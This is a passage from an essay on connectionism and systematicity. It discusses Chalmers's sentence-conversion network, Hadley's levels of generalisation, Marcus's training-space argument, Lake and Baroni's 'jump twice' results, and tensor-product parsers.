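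In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) tested the causal claim experimentally. One network learned to compress the syntactic trees of 250 sentences, such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John", into vectors of 13 numbers. A second network learned to turn the vector of an active sentence into the vector of its passive version without first extracting the words. After training on 75 pairs, it converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, and the reverse conversion was equally accurate.

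This is good evidence that processing can respond to structure without physically separate parts. It is weaker evidence of systematicity than the perfect score suggests, because the first network had been trained on all 250 sentences, so the test vectors were new only to the second network. Each word would also have occurred in each position about 15 times among the 75 training pairs, since each position had five possible words.

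Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that a single successful network would not be enough, because connectionists have to explain why minds must be systematic. The same architecture could be wired to represent "a loves b" without "b loves a". Chalmers answered that a brain wired differently might not be systematic either. The relevant test is whether a system that develops normally becomes systematic under a range of conditions. For networks, this would mean training many from different starting weights and on different samples of text, and checking whether nearly all of them generalise.

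### A displaced clause under both tests

In Elman's plots, the network's path through a relative clause is a displaced copy of its path through the main clause. This copy does not meet Fodor and McLaughlin's definition of a constituent, because the network has only its current state and the whole copy is never physically present at one moment. It looks like a constituent in the plot because the plot shows its beginning, end and recognisable shape together.

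A path might still meet van Gelder's criterion. If every level of nesting added the same displacement, one could recover a word's role and depth by subtraction. But van Gelder requires that the parts themselves be recoverable, including which noun and which verb the clause contained. Training on prediction gives a network little pressure to keep these. After "boys who Mary chases", the network's state must indicate that a plural subject still needs a verb, but it can lose both "Mary" and "chases" without making the predictions worse. One could measure how much the state retains by training a decoder to reproduce the clause from the state after its last word, then testing the decoder on new sentences.

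Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for causes can also be put to an experimental test. After "boy who boys chase", Elman's network should predict a singular verb, since "chase" already has its object. In a main clause, "boys chase" needs a noun next. If the displacement encodes which clause the network is processing, subtracting it from the state after "chase" should make the network predict a noun. Experimenters have changed LSTMs' agreement predictions by adjusting their states in a similar way, but Elman did not alter his network's states. Success would show that the displacement affects prediction, but not that the clause is a unit, because a simple record of embedding depth could have the same effect.

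### Words in positions they have never had

Generalisation offers a way to compare networks with speakers without first agreeing on what a constituent is. In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley graded systematicity by how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences:

| Level | What the network can process |
|---|---|
| Weak | New sentences, after training that put every word in every position the grammar allows |
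| Quasi | Also new sentences with embedded clauses, if each word in a clause had the same position in some simple training sentence |
| Strong | New simple and embedded sentences with known words in positions they never had in training |

Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic and that none of the networks he reviewed, including Elman's, had been shown to be. Elman tested his network on new sentences, but his vocabulary was so small that the training sentences would have put each common noun in every common position many times. Chalmers's conversion test has the same limitation.

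Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that feedforward and recurrent networks, as researchers were then using them, could not show strong systematicity. He also thought the dispute over concatenative and functional composition was irrelevant. Phillips and Halford later found that simple recurrent networks generalised less than their human subjects did.

Christiansen and Chater replied to Hadley in 1994 with a mixed result. Their SRN could handle a noun in phrases joined by "and" that had never appeared there in training, but it failed with another noun in possessives.

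The psychologist Gary Marcus gave a reason for such failures in 1998. Suppose the network learns sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", and must then complete "a blicket is a" with a word it has never seen. When each word has its own input unit, the training step for the weight from word j to hidden unit i is

ΔW_ij = -η δ_i x_j

where η is the step size, δ_i is the error signal at the hidden unit, and x_j is 1 when the network reads word j and 0 otherwise. For "blicket", x_j is always 0 during training, so its input weights never change from their random starting values. The output side is worse. With a softmax, every training step pushes down the score of each word that didn't come next. "Blicket" never comes next, so the network learns not to predict it anywhere, however often it has seen other words repeated. Marcus called the region covered by the trained values the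 training space and argued that such networks cannot extend a general rule like "repeat the word" outside it.

Elman's invented word "zog" is consistent with Marcus's argument about entirely new words, because the familiar words before it determined its place in the tree and the network never had to predict it. In 1998 Elman answered Marcus with an SRN trained on "boy" in only some of the positions where human nouns can occur. The network extended "boy" to a missing position because the word otherwise behaved like similar words. This supports generalisation to new positions, but Marcus's argument about entirely new words still holds.

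Another reply is to change the input so that words share features, such as their sounds. A new word can then activate units that training has already adjusted. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants who had heard patterns like "ga ti ga" could tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", although all the syllables were new. Seidenberg and Elman then trained a network in advance to judge whether each syllable matched the one before, and it generalised to new syllables. Marcus objected that a rule for sameness had supplied the training signal. The dispute then shifted from what a network can represent to how much help its training may give it.

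### "Jump twice"

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni extended the dispute to larger recurrent networks. They trained SRNs, LSTMs and GRUs, with and without attention, to translate commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. One recurrent network processed the command and another produced the actions. The table gives the highest accuracy any of their networks reached on each test.

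| What was new in the test | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection of commands | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the networks had learned the tested command only in isolation, along with many combinations of other commands. A person who knows "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" has no trouble with "jump twice", but the networks nearly always had trouble with it. "Turn left" was easier because its action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had learned to produce it in longer sequences. In training they had produced JUMP only on its own, which fits Marcus's point that each output has to be trained in suitable contexts.

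The hidden states showed the same gap. The state after "run twice" was close to the state after "look twice", but the states after "jump" and "jump twice" had no such close neighbors. The path for a new combination did not have the same shape as the paths for familiar ones. An analyst who had plotted only "run", "look" and "walk" would have seen an orderly arrangement and might have concluded that the network had a general way of representing "twice".

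Lake and Baroni reported a much better result in 2023, using a transformer and a different kind of training. In each training episode, the network received a few examples from a new artificial grammar and had to interpret new instructions in it. Word meanings changed between episodes, so memorising them didn't help, and the network had to combine what the examples showed. On one such task, people gave the fully systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. With this training, the network also made few errors on the "jump" test, but it still failed when the test required longer outputs than it had practised.

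The change of architecture was probably not essential, since Lake had solved the "jump" test in 2019 with similar training and LSTMs that had an external memory. Both results show that networks trained for composition can behave systematically on the kinds of problem they have practised. The results do not satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin, because the same broad types of network can still learn to be unsystematic. They also do not confirm Elman's account, because both models could look back at stored examples instead of relying on a single state.

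### Explaining or summarising

If a trained network does generalise and its path has a tidy shape, that shape might explain the network's behaviour or only summarise it. In classical work, a researcher usually starts with a theory of the task and writes a program that follows it, but with a trained network, the theory comes afterwards. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in *Associative Engines* (1993) that this later analysis can still explain what the network has learned, though the network may not be able to use the analyst's categories as objects in other tasks.

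In *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997), William Ramsey argued that one could stop calling hidden units and weights representations without losing anything from the explanation. The activations cause the output whether or not anyone labels one of them "plural". For a network trained on a^n b^n, one could derive every prediction from the fixed points and eigenvalues without mentioning a count.

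This derivation does not explain why the network succeeds. The network predicts correctly because its state varies with the number of unmatched a's, which is true whether the state oscillates or spirals. Describing the state as a count therefore captures what these mechanisms share. That description is justified if it also predicts something, such as how the output will change when an experimenter replaces one count with another.

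By this standard, some of the patterns in earlier sections explain more than others. The network never computes the averages in Elman's 1990 cluster tree, so they can summarise its behaviour but cannot cause a prediction. But a difference between individual states can cause one if the weights carry it to the output. An account of the displaced clauses would therefore need to show how the weights produce and use the displacement, and then predict responses to sentences that were not used to find it.

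Elman had already warned that when people say a network has learned "implicit" rules, they often mean only that they can't yet formulate what it does. He expected better analysis to provide new notations for such rules, perhaps quite unlike those of grammar.

### Parsers built by hand

Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by designing the vectors themselves. beim Graben and Gerth (2018), in *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars*, use Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which combine a vector for each item with a vector for its role. Suppose "John" is (1, 0), "girl" is (0, 1), the subject role is (0.6, 0.8) and the object role is (0.8, -0.6). Multiplying every number of a word's vector by every number of its role's vector, then adding the results, gives:

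| Sentence (leaving out the verb) | John's row | Girl's row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, -0.6) |
| The girl loves John | (0.8, -0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row by the subject role, entry by entry, and adding the products. John's row gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the girl's gives 0.48 - 0.48 = 0, so the answer is (1, 0), or "John". Both sentences are made from the same two words and two roles, as Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

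Beim Graben and Gerth code whole syntactic trees in this manner and prove that simple operations on the vectors, linear within each region of the space, can do the work of building the trees. If V(t) is the vector for tree t, and M is the vector operation for merging two trees, then

V(merge(t₁, t₂)) = M(V(t₁), V(t₂))

Parsing "Douglas loved deadlines" therefore produces a series of vectors that each correspond to a known set of partial trees. This path also differs from Elman's because its points do not follow the order of reading. The parser starts with all the words, and each step is an operation on trees. It relies on an outside source, which the researchers call an oracle, to arrange the partial trees in the right order.

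The dispute continues even when a path is designed to encode a tree. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, rejects Smolensky's claim that trees encoded in vectors explain systematicity "acausally". Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky and denies that these vectors merely implement a classical system. By Chalmers's criterion, a system implements classical processing if it must always extract the parts of a structure before working on them, and the operations that beim Graben and Gerth translate into vectors include extracting subtrees.

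Such parsers could test the method used to study trained networks. One could show an analyst a plot of a parser's path along a few principal components, without revealing the code, and ask them to recover the tree. If they couldn't, failing to see constituents in a trained network's path would be weak evidence that the network has none.
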